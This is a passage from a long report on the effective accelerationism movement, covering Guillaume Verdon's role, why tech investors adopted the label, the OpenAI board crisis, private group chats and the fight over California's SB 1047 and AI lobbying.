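The word "decel" also lumps together people who want different things. Verdon puts AI-safety advocates in the same category as the degrowth movement, which wants rich economies to shrink, although many people who worry about AI favour economic growth. He suggested to Fridman that foreign adversaries had amplified such ideologies, but conceded that this was "more conspiratorial". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues in its title against dividing opinion into two camps. By late November 2023, however, readers needed the two-camp vocabulary to follow the news. The paper's bibliography lists a TechCrunch article from 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, on doomers, decels and "how to flaunt your AI priors".

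Insults can also put off people who might otherwise agree. Fortune quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who supports faster building and innovation, warning in October 2023 that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. The founders also cannot control whom others call a "decel". 404 Media later applied the word to Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported, in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

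### Builders as heroes

Verdon offered engineers a flattering picture of themselves as well as an enemy. He said in an audio room in 2023 that he wanted to make them the heroes after seeing friends who worked on powerful technologies become depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". Kevin Roose quotes the remark in *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column from December 2023. Verdon advised engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy to resign and start a company.

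People readily repeat a message that makes their own work sound heroic, and founders who repeat e/acc's message are also advertising their businesses. The message seems to have helped some of the people who adopted it. Verdon told Manifold that he regularly hears from former doomers who were miserable until they found e/acc, including one who founded a company instead of joining an AI-safety laboratory. These accounts may well be sincere, but people who regretted following his advice have less reason to write to him.

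An identity is also harder to revise than an opinion. Daniel Bashir, an editor at the AI magazine The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés that committed adherents tie their identities closely to being "builders" or founders. Verdon thinks people in Berkeley's AI-safety community resist his arguments because they would lose their friends if they changed their minds. A founder whose friends and investors all use the e/acc suffix is under much the same pressure.

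### Hyperstition

Verdon justifies all this with hyperstition, Nick Land's word for an idea that becomes true partly because people believe it. He told Fridman that in late 2021 and early 2022 algorithms were spreading pessimism about the future, and that people who expect a bad future help to bring it about, so he felt some responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". If he is right, posting a hopeful meme does a little good in itself, so every follower has a reason to post more.

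Believing something can sometimes help make it true. A bank can fail when its depositors stop trusting it, even if its loans have not changed. Start-ups also depend on belief, because they must persuade people to join before there is a product. Verdon says his company, Extropic, would not exist if he had not been slightly unreasonably optimistic about redesigning computer chips.

His best example is the doomers, who he argues described human-level AI so vividly that laboratory leaders saw a valuable product and recruited worried researchers to build it. John Greer, one of the film-makers, partly agreed. He noted that Altman had given some credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, and that people at the Berkeley conference where they were speaking regretted having helped to speed AI up. The warnings drew talented people into building the technology, but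 it does not follow that they made catastrophe more likely, because they also produced a field of people trying to prevent it.

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. In the late 1990s, programmers who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 spent years correcting the dates in their software, and little went wrong. Belief in a danger may draw people towards it or lead them to take precautions, and which effect is larger depends on the case. Verdon considers only the first effect when he tells worried people that AI doom would be much less likely if they stopped thinking about it.

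Hyperstition is also bad for accuracy, because someone who thinks optimism makes good outcomes more likely has a motive to repeat hopeful claims without checking them. Verdon told Fridman that the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but he also said that the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future statistically likely.

### From audio rooms to a nightclub

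The founders' discussions on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service, were small at first. Bayeslord recalled five to twenty people in a room at three or four in the morning. Verdon says the first newsletter grew out of notes written after one long session. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* also traces the community to Spaces, and its manifestos to the newsletter platform Substack. By March 2023 Andreessen had joined the discussions and was asking whether his views qualified as e/acc.

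Journalists were slower to take an interest. Roose first heard of e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissed it as a fringe novelty. He changed his mind after prominent investors adopted it, and most of the well-known coverage dates from the last four months of 2023.

In November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI held a developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub nearby for a party called "Keep AI Open". Roose describes it as a coming-out party for the movement. Grimes, who had warned the founders about their manner eight months earlier, played a DJ set. One banner read "Accelerate or Die". Another showed a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", a slogan from the Texas Revolution that American gun owners often use. An AI start-up handed out fliers. People who had known one another mainly online, through cartoon avatars, could now meet in person,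 dance and look for jobs.

The banner made AI software look like a personal possession that the government might confiscate. Verdon still uses the comparison. He told Manifold that Americans need a right to computing power equivalent to the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

### Forbes identifies Beff Jezos

Forbes revealed Verdon's identity a few weeks after the party. Verdon told Fridman that the magazine's reporters matched his voice in past talks with that of Beff Jezos on Twitter Spaces. They also searched company filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. Verdon then identified himself publicly and disclosed more about Extropic than he had planned, including that it had raised $14.1 million.

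Verdon thinks Forbes was wrong to reveal his identity. He had created the account while working on secret projects at Google and chose a name that would make people suspect an Amazon employee. He found that he thought more freely when nobody knew who he was, and the pseudonym let readers judge his ideas without considering his credentials. He said powerful people would now know where to apply pressure to silence him.

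These are good reasons for pseudonymity in general, but Forbes had a good argument too. Verdon was attacking AI regulation while building a company that planned to sell AI hardware, and his readers could not account for that interest because they did not know about it. He also told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their decisions, and the public has reason to want to know who has that kind of influence.

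The unmasking does not seem to have hurt the movement. Roose thought it removed some of the mystique without dampening followers' enthusiasm. Sympathetic podcasters treated Verdon as the injured party, and part of an episode of Upstream with Erik Torenberg dealt with the question of why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous. Besides posting jokes from a pseudonymous account, Verdon could now promote e/acc in a three-hour interview as a physicist and founder, and he told Fridman that the movement was large enough for serious debates.

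By June 2026 he was describing the campaign as a "memetic war" for space in people's minds. He thinks policy drifts towards wherever opinion is concentrated, so creating a new concentration of opinion would stop governments from over-regulating AI. "And we won, right? At least for now," he told Manifold. His evidence is that the movement grew and the Trump administration then adopted an AI policy he likes. That sequence is consistent with his theory, but the administration might have chosen the same policy if he had never opened the account.

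### How many people it reached

Nobody appears to have published a sound measurement of how far e/acc spread, whether by counting profiles with the suffix, studying the movement's network or analysing search interest. The suffix is distinctive and should have been easy to count, but Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, just as the label was taking off. Search data are hard to use because people also look up "EACC" to find Kenya's anti-corruption commission.

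The available follower numbers cover only Verdon's account. Verdon says he had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes was preparing its story, and Santiago Cortés reported 67,100 shortly after the story appeared. If both figures are right, his audience quickly grew by about a third, which suggests the Forbes exposure helped him. Some of the new followers were presumably journalists, critics and people enjoying the argument.

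Studies of the wider debate help only a little:

- *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, maps the AI conversation on Twitter. Its author chose about 50 accounts by hand, followed their connections outwards and used AI to score each account's last 1,000 posts for relevance. The method depends on whom the author considered worth starting from. It also excludes accounts with more than 300,000 followers, which removes Andreessen.
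- *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examines posts about an open letter on AI. Software that rates the emotional tone of text missed a change in the conversation that the researchers could see for themselves, so they coded keywords instead. Such software would probably do worse with a movement that jokes on purpose.
- *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' conclusions about AI risk. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral, or about 8%. The neutral share was 15% for jobs and 34% for human relationships. Opinion on existential risk is therefore polarised, as Verdon intended, but the study does not test whether e/acc had anything to do with it.

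Without a count of its members, people judge the movement's size by how often they see it, and they often see Verdon. Grace noticed that he had perhaps the most screen time of any optimist in another documentary, *The AI Doc*. In her essay, she asked whether there were really many e/accs and said she could think of very few notable ones. One suggestion she made is that some people take up the label mainly to troll, because it makes them attractive villains. A film about AI danger needs someone to argue the other side, and Verdon is an obvious choice, as a physicist who calls himself Beff Jezos and agrees to be interviewed. The movement could therefore have stayed small while its name became the standard label for opposition to AI safety.

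## Why founders and investors adopted it, and the private channels they used

A small movement can still matter if rich and well-connected people join it. By December 2023, "several dozen" prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with e/acc, according to Baker-White's *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (2023). Few of them explained why at any length, and those who did gave different reasons.

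### Who took up the label

Marc Andreessen was the most important recruit. In a March 2023 audio discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and asked the founders whether that made him e/acc. He said most accelerationists on the left and right want to speed things up to break them, but he wanted more technology and economic growth. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that when the economy stops growing, politics becomes a fight over how to divide what exists. Guillaume Verdon, speaking as Beff Jezos, told him he had "nailed it".

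Andreessen's answer did not mention thermodynamics. He had made much the same case in an April 2020 essay called "It's Time to Build", two years before e/acc had a name, so he already agreed with the movement when he joined it.

Garry Tan had closer personal ties to the founders. He called Verdon "brother", according to Baker-White, and The Free Press reported in December 2023 that he had invested in Verdon's company, Extropic. Chris Prucha, who co-founded the note-taking company Notion, told The Free Press that e/acc was fighting a "two-front war" to save San Francisco and defeat the AI doomers. He described GrowSF, a local political group that he and Tan support, as the movement's first "physical manifestation". GrowSF wants more housing, better mathematics teaching and a well-funded police department, goals that many people who worry about AI catastrophe would also support.

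The New Atlantis also lists Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the software company Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former official, among the people who took an interest. Amjad Masad, who runs the programming platform Replit, joined the March 2023 discussion and argued for letting AI models circulate freely. He complained that outside developers had no good open model to experiment with, which was a matter of principle for him and also a practical problem for his company.

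Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of the industry's most famous figures, did not fully embrace e/acc. Altman joked with Jezos on Twitter but did not call himself e/acc. Musk praised Jezos's memes but also signed the letter asking for a pause.

### An older taste for light regulation

Masad told the founders that they had named something many people already believed, and a survey from six years earlier supports him. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a survey of technology entrepreneurs from the last week of February 2017. The researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents, and most of the rest were millionaires. They put the same questions to 1,152 political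 donors and 1,636 members of the public.

The entrepreneurs were mostly Democrats. About 75% supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and fewer than 9% supported Donald Trump. About 96% favoured same-sex marriage, 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% supported raising taxes on people who earn more than $1 million a year.

On regulation, they resembled Republican donors. For example, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. The researchers also asked people to choose between four combinations of views:

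| | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, do tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

Nearly 80% of the entrepreneurs opposed tight regulation, but most of those opponents were not libertarians. Only 23.5% of all the entrepreneurs said they would like to live in a society where the government provides nothing except defence and policing.

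Broockman and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, self-interest. They asked half of each group whether Uber was right to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether florists were right to raise prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were unfair. Since hardly any of the entrepreneurs sold flowers, they were defending a principle, though people who run any kind of business may like the idea that sellers can set their own prices.

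The researchers also asked about regulation of three technology industries (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). The entrepreneurs opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by almost the same margin for both groups of industries. If they had only been protecting their own industry, the margin should have been clearly larger for technology. Computer science students at Stanford University, many of whom go on to found companies, were also less supportive of regulation than biology students there, although self-interest may have influenced some of them, since they were presumably already planning to get rich.

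The survey is limited evidence about e/acc because it covered founders and chief executives rather than venture capitalists, and its questions did not mention AI. Still, it suggests that technology founders would have been receptive to a movement against AI regulation, whoever started it.

Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, predicted in an interview with Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that technology elites would stay with the Democrats and move the party to the right on regulation. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, he described the choice in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as one between "voice" inside the party and "exit" from it. But several of the most prominent investors chose exit. Their dislike of regulation was long-standing, so it cannot by itself explain why they left when they did.

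### Money, grievance and rivalry

Founders and investors had a clear financial motive for adopting e/acc. Business Insider pointed out in January 2024 that many of its proponents were investors, founders and engineers who stood to gain from it. 404 Media argued that Andreessen's wish to leave decisions about AI to markets favours venture capitalists. A firm like his owns stakes in many young companies, and a licensing system would cost those companies proportionally more than it would cost Google.

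An investor's holdings can benefit from conflicting policies, though. Andreessen's firm, a16z, also owned shares in OpenAI, which might have benefited from licensing rules that limited competition. Accelerationists, in turn, accuse the other side of self-interest. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder and author, told The Free Press that large companies use AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups from competing. Both accusations may be correct, since start-up investors and established companies can each prefer the rules that suit them.

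Verdon made the movement comfortable for rich people. "I'm for billionaires," he told Lex Fridman, in remarks that Fortune highlighted. He compared their power to "proof-of-stake voting", a system in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency have more say over its transactions. Fred Turner, a Stanford professor who has studied accelerationism, explained its appeal differently, telling Baker-White that people who persuade others that engineering can solve social problems gain power that would normally belong to governments.

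Investors had opposed regulation for decades without the e/acc label, and internet memes are an unlikely way to begin serious lobbying, so money does not explain why anyone would choose it. Writing in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova attributes the choice to wounded pride. She describes an industry that the public had adored until about 2016 and then blamed for Trump's election, high rents and damage to people's attention. Many of the people who liked e/acc did not work on AI, and she thinks they were drawn to its message that they should stop apologising.

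Anger at the Biden administration mattered a great deal, but mostly later. Biden's regulators sued several cryptocurrency companies in 2023, including Coinbase, an early a16z investment. When Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024, they cited crypto and AI policy and a proposed tax on gains from investments not yet sold. Andreessen has since said that officials told him in spring 2024 that the government would let only a few large companies control AI. Former officials dispute this. Trump White House spokesman Kush Desai similarly criticized the Biden administration, telling Basu that Trump talks to technology leaders "instead of castigating them".

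These complaints better explain the change of party than the adoption of the "e/acc" label. Andreessen and Tan had "e/acc" in their profiles by early September 2023, before Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October. In March, Andreessen was worried about the European Union. He said it had given up on inventing technology and now hoped to lead the world in regulating it, and that global companies would end up applying the strictest rules everywhere. The movement was also not yet partisan. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, its adherents split roughly evenly between left and right.

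The administration did give accelerationists a reason to feel unwelcome soon afterwards. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, rejected "effective acceleration" by name at a defence conference as too dangerous for AI. The movement, launched as a joke nineteen months earlier, was by then well known enough for a cabinet member to condemn it.

Dislike of effective altruism fits the timing better. In the March discussion, Andreessen described a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who would plan civilisation's future and impose the plan through the state. He called this the communist impulse. In his account, Lenin was a crank whose articles almost nobody read until the German government sent him back to Russia with money in 1917. He concluded that we should beware of people with a complete philosophy, and of governments that support them. He seems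 not to have noticed that the pseudonymous writers he was talking to also had a complete philosophy, and that he was well placed to find them support.

Bayeslord said that he and Verdon had grown alarmed in early 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire donor with ties to EA, was starting to influence politics. To Bayeslord, Bankman-Fried's money and a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked like parts of one project. The paper considered whether global surveillance might be necessary to stop someone from using a technology to destroy civilisation. Bostrom was exploring what would follow if such technologies existed, but people who already distrusted EA had little reason to read him generously.

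The rivals also knew one another. Verdon said that members of both movements went to the same parties. An investor could meet effective altruists at dinner, in a start-up's office and sometimes on its board. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI that November, as saying that EA and e/acc are "mostly the same people". Shear thought they differed only over whether the end of humanity would be a problem. His view is unfair to the many accelerationists who expect AI to go well, but it helps explain the bitterness between the two movements.

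Status among peers probably helped too, although people seldom admit to it. The journalist Tim Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, called the tag a "new profile badge of honour" for founders who had once displayed cartoon apes from the cryptocurrency boom. Investors had another reason to use the tag, because they compete to fund talented engineers. It was easy to add or remove, and it was good marketing because it showed engineers that investors admired them.

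### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors could do this because OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit, whose board still controlled the business. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, and they did not have to consult the investors.

*Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) covers the reaction that weekend, when nobody outside the company knew why Altman had been dismissed. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication, who told "doomer people" that they had used up their one chance. Verdon, posting as Jezos, replied that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate institutions and take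 them over. He advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

David Sacks reached a similar position without using effective accelerationism's vocabulary. He wanted Altman reinstated, a new board of founders and investors with their own money at stake, and the non-profit converted into an ordinary company. He also thought Musk should receive shares in return for his early donations.

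Altman returned on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The Free Press described the four days as a contest between EA and e/acc for the soul of Silicon Valley and concluded that "the e/accs are in control". This account had some basis, since two of the directors who removed Altman supported EA. The Free Press also quoted an anonymous source who said that almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatening to resign had an e/acc outlook.

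One anonymous source is weak evidence for what several hundred people believed, and the employees had a more ordinary motive. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also fits the story poorly, because he voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

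Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributes the two-camp framing of Altman's firing to the media. Later evidence mostly counts against that framing. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety or the pace of development. The two explanations are partly connected, because directors who think a product could be dangerous have more reason to insist on a chief executive they can trust.

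Before the crisis, a founder could add "e/acc" to a profile without opposing anyone in particular. During it, the argument about AI became one about whether a board could remove a popular founder, which matters to every founder and investor, including those with no opinion about AI. The Independent later summarised the movement's recruitment pitch as "whose side are you on?"

It is hard to measure how many people joined e/acc because of the crisis. Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos two weeks later, so the surge of articles about e/acc that December had at least two causes.

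### The private group chats

Investors and founders had been discussing politics privately for several years by then. The main account is Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025), for which the journalist Ben Smith interviewed about 20 participants. He describes a network of chats on the encrypted messaging services WhatsApp and Signal, with Andreessen at its centre.

The network grew quickly during the pandemic. In spring 2020 Sriram Krishnan, then a consultant, started a WhatsApp group called "Build" with about a dozen leading figures in Silicon Valley. He and Andreessen wanted to recreate the free conversation of early internet forums. Within a year Krishnan had started dozens more groups, on subjects such as engineering, design and AI. Erik Torenberg, an entrepreneur and podcaster, independently set up groups for founders and for political discussion.

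At first the politics was mostly local. Two participants told Ben Smith that people rarely mentioned Trump. Executives complained about employees who wanted them to endorse causes they did not believe in, and discussed how to defeat San Francisco's progressive district attorney, Chesa Boudin.

A broader Signal group, called "Everything Is Fine", brought Andreessen together with liberal writers who had signed a public letter in defence of free speech in July 2020, and with conservatives such as the activist Chris Rufo. In July 2021 two of the writers, Kmele Foster and Thomas Chatterton Williams, co-wrote a newspaper article opposing state laws against teaching critical race theory, an academic approach to racism. They thought the laws were censorship. The conservatives thought the article was a betrayal, Andreessen attacked Williams personally, and the group broke up about a year after it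 began.

Rufo told Ben Smith that he had seen the chats as a good way "to radicalize tech elites", whom he considered the right's most promising new allies. This is the clearest statement of intent in the article, but Rufo is a political activist describing his own success.

In May 2022, the same month Jezos announced e/acc, Andreessen asked Richard Hanania, a conservative academic, to create a chat of "smart right-wing people". Hanania recruited eight or ten, among them Torenberg and Katherine Boyle, an investor at a16z, and later added the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He came to see the group as a "vehicle for groupthink". When he objected that Trump's claims about the 2020 election were false, he felt that the others did not want to hear it because they cared more about defeating the left. He left in June 2023. A friend of Andreessen's told Ben Smith that Hanania was the one whose politics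 had changed. Both men's politics may have changed, and the messages that might settle the question no longer exist.

Torenberg started the largest known group, "Chatham House", in summer 2024. He named it after a British think tank known for its rule protecting speakers' privacy. Its roughly 300 members included the economist Larry Summers, the Democratic analyst David Shor, the investor Mark Cuban and the conservative broadcaster Ben Shapiro. Torenberg said he wanted the left and right to have real conversations. Two conservative members said they saw it as a way to win undecided centrists over to the Republicans.

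### From private agreement to public opinion

Members used the chats to try out arguments before making them in public. They could drop or improve an argument at little risk because they could set their messages to disappear, after as little as 30 seconds. Krishnan wrote that every group needs one or two provocateurs who keep supplying ideas, and Andreessen and the investor Balaji Srinivasan did this in many groups at once. Members who came to agree then posted on X, wrote newsletters and appeared on podcasts, so audiences met the same opinion from several people they took to be independent.

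Williams, who saw this from the inside, said that an outsider would think "everyone was arriving at conclusions independently". Krishnan called group chats "the memetic upstream of mainstream opinion". Ben Smith reports that members helped bring the monarchist writer Curtis Yarvin into the mainstream and developed a shared dislike of the technology reporter Taylor Lorenz. He also describes an argument between Cuban and the Republican entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy that began in a chat and became a podcast debate.

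Wealth also affected what people said. One participant noticed writers "bending toward the billionaires", including some who prided themselves on their independence. No one had to tell them to, because Andreessen replied to messages more than almost anyone else, and an ambitious writer could see which opinions pleased him.

Mark Halperin, a political journalist, told Ben Smith that Trump supporters used overlapping chats to share tactics, strategy and "ad hoc assignments". If he is right, at least some groups did more than talk, although he gave no example of an assignment.

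Ben Smith's article is about Silicon Valley's general move to the right, not AI policy. AI appears only as the topic of one of Krishnan's early groups and in Krishnan's later job title, and none of the messages Smith quotes concerns e/acc or AI regulation. Most of the messages are gone, so Smith reconstructed events from people's memories and a few recent screenshots. The "Chatham House" chat began too late to explain why investors adopted e/acc in 2023. The chats show that the people who later promoted acceleration had a fast private way to reach agreement, but not that they used it to promote acceleration.

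Critics disagree about how much the chats mattered. Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology, thinks the chats turned a group of similar but politically unorganised rich people into a class with a common strategy, and doubts that this required an organiser like Rufo. He also points to the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, in which a WhatsApp group of more than 200 founders seems to have played a large part. The run shows how fast such a group can act together, but the founders already shared a strong interest in getting their money out.

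Lehmann (2025), in *The Group Chat From Hell Has Been Exposed*, finds the conversations dull and self-congratulatory, much like any other email list. *And then the Russian Apologists Left, Complaining about TDS*, a post on the political blog emptywheel, objects that far-right organisers were already using similar chats in 2015. Ben Smith partly anticipates this objection, mentioning groups of anti-Trump liberals, Black political leaders and television producers. He once belonged to JournoList, an email group of several hundred people founded by the columnist Ezra Klein, and came to think its critics were partly right about the pressure to conform.

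Participants defend the chats as places where people could disagree openly. Torenberg said that social media in 2020 felt like a monoculture, and that the groups let people debate and discover that they were not alone. Andreessen compared the chats to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around by hand. He said the conversations should have happened in public, and would have if people had not feared censorship. The comparison is overblown for a billionaire who could publish whatever he liked, but some members could have lost their jobs.

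The few surviving messages support them on one point, which is that members did argue. In April 2025 the investor Joe Lonsdale told Srinivasan in "Chatham House" that a "crazy China mind virus" had taken him over. The same month, members criticised Trump's tariffs so strongly that Sacks called the group worthless and asked Torenberg to create one "with just smart people". Sacks, Carlson and two others left. But members preferred to keep their disagreements private. When Ben Smith asked about the quarrel over China, Lonsdale and Srinivasan both quickly posted on X that they were friends, and Lonsdale wrote that they would always be on the same side against "communists and lefty journalists".

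### The podcasts

Podcasts gave the same circle a public outlet. In Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), dated 11 March, Torenberg and his co-host Dan Romero talked to e/acc's founders, Jezos and Bayeslord, for more than two hours. They also invited Nathan Labenz, and the show notes list a segment on the case for AI safety about an hour in. Moment of Zen later discussed the OpenAI crisis and interviewed Verdon three days after Forbes named him. Andreessen's firm hired Torenberg in April 2025.

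Lonsdale also hosted Verdon, in an episode titled *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. These connections between the chats and e/acc are better evidence than guesses about deleted messages, because they are public and involve some of the same people. But one would also expect such connections if friendly hosts were looking for interesting guests.

*All-In*, which Sacks hosts with three other investors, became the most politically important of these programmes. Trump was a guest in June 2024, during his campaign. According to Basu, by September 2026 the podcast's network was sending ideas and people into the White House, and its hosts portrayed warnings about AI as an orchestrated campaign in an episode that month.

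Basu's clearest example of an idea that spread this way is Trump Accounts, a government programme of investment accounts for children. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in as a host of the podcast, helped devise the programme and then promoted it. The podcast's influence on AI policy is harder to separate from that of Sacks, who had direct access to the president.

Jason Calacanis, the moderator, criticises Trump over Iran and inflation but shares the other hosts' view that AI is revolutionary, so listeners hear more argument about the president than about the technology. Desai told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts with a variety of opinions, but Calacanis has no seat on the science council.

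## From slogan to lobbying and election money

Investors needed lobbyists, friendly candidates and a lot of money to change the law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm, a16z, said in December 2023 that it would start giving money to "techno-optimist" politicians. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, reports that by July 2024 it had put nearly $50 million into political action committees. Most of this went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, so the firm's first techno-optimist money went mainly to defending crypto. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their 2024 primaries.

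### Little Tech and the endorsement of Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out what their firm wanted from politics in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to large established companies such as Google. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and say that the firm takes part only in political fights that affect them. Like the manifesto, the essay repeatedly starts sentences with "We believe", but it is about agencies, taxes and American supremacy in technology.

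The name was well chosen, since politicians in both parties like to be seen helping small businesses. But it understated the financial power of the cause's sponsors, who managed tens of billions of dollars.

Eleven days later, in a podcast episode called *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) said they would support Donald Trump. A gunman had shot at Trump three days earlier, and Elon Musk had endorsed Trump soon afterwards. Andreessen and Horowitz were joining a shift that was already under way. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the industry, points out that prominent technology figures had spent most of a year looking for someone else who could beat Biden, and that David Sacks had already held a large fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco.

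They gave three main reasons:

- **Tax.** Biden had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, counting gains on investments they had not sold. Andreessen called this the final straw. He argued that founders would owe tax on shares they could not sell, which would make start-ups unworkable. This was a fair worry about the general idea, but the Treasury's version let people whose wealth was mostly in untradeable assets defer the tax on those assets, for a charge.
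- **Crypto.** They thought Biden's regulators were trying to destroy the industry through lawsuits instead of writing clear rules for it.
- **AI.** Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform promised to repeal it.

The tax would have applied to both men personally, and the firm had large crypto holdings, so AI was probably not the decisive reason. In October 2024, after Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told employees that he and his wife would make a significant donation to support her, citing a long friendship. This looks more like an investor protecting his interests than someone following a doctrine, though a committed accelerationist could also have donated to gain influence with both sides.

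### California's SB 1047

The investors were also fighting SB 1047, a bill in their home state of California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces AI companies' involvement in elections to the dispute over the bill.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Their developers would have had to:

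- write and publish a safety plan, and follow it;
- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and leave whistleblowers alone.

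California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

The bill's opponents included a16z, Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so Little Tech and Big Tech were on the same side. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up a16z had funded. Its supporters included Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

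Some of the opponents' claims were wrong. Y Combinator and a16z warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their models. Early drafts did make developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so a developer would not commit it by making a wrong prediction. Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August anyway. Opponents also said the shutdown rule would end open-weight AI, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded, but by then the rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. Those who said the bill would crush small start-ups ignored the $100 million threshold, which hardly any small start-ups came near.

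Some of the opponents' arguments were stronger. A company that released its model's weights could still have been sued over how other people used them, which might have made Meta and others reluctant to release their most capable models. The first draft was also much tougher than the last. It would have set up a new state agency and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred. People who read that draft in the spring had reason for alarm, but some of them were still describing it in August as if it were the current bill. Opponents also questioned the motives of a sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, because its founder, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his shares in the company in July.

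The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Rogelberg says Newsom worried that the bill would stifle innovation and was too broad. In his veto message, Newsom also argued that it was too narrow, because a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as an expensive one. Accelerationists would not welcome that argument, since it points towards regulating more models. The investors got the veto they wanted, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi had also opposed the bill, and it is impossible to tell whose opposition mattered most.

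### Lobbying

AI companies hired more lobbyists in Washington over the same period. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. These totals are a poor measure of influence on AI policy, because companies list the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each. Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy and child safety. Companies also spend on state politics. Kimelman (2026), in *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics*, reports that technology companies involved in AI and crypto spent $39 million on influence in California in 2025.

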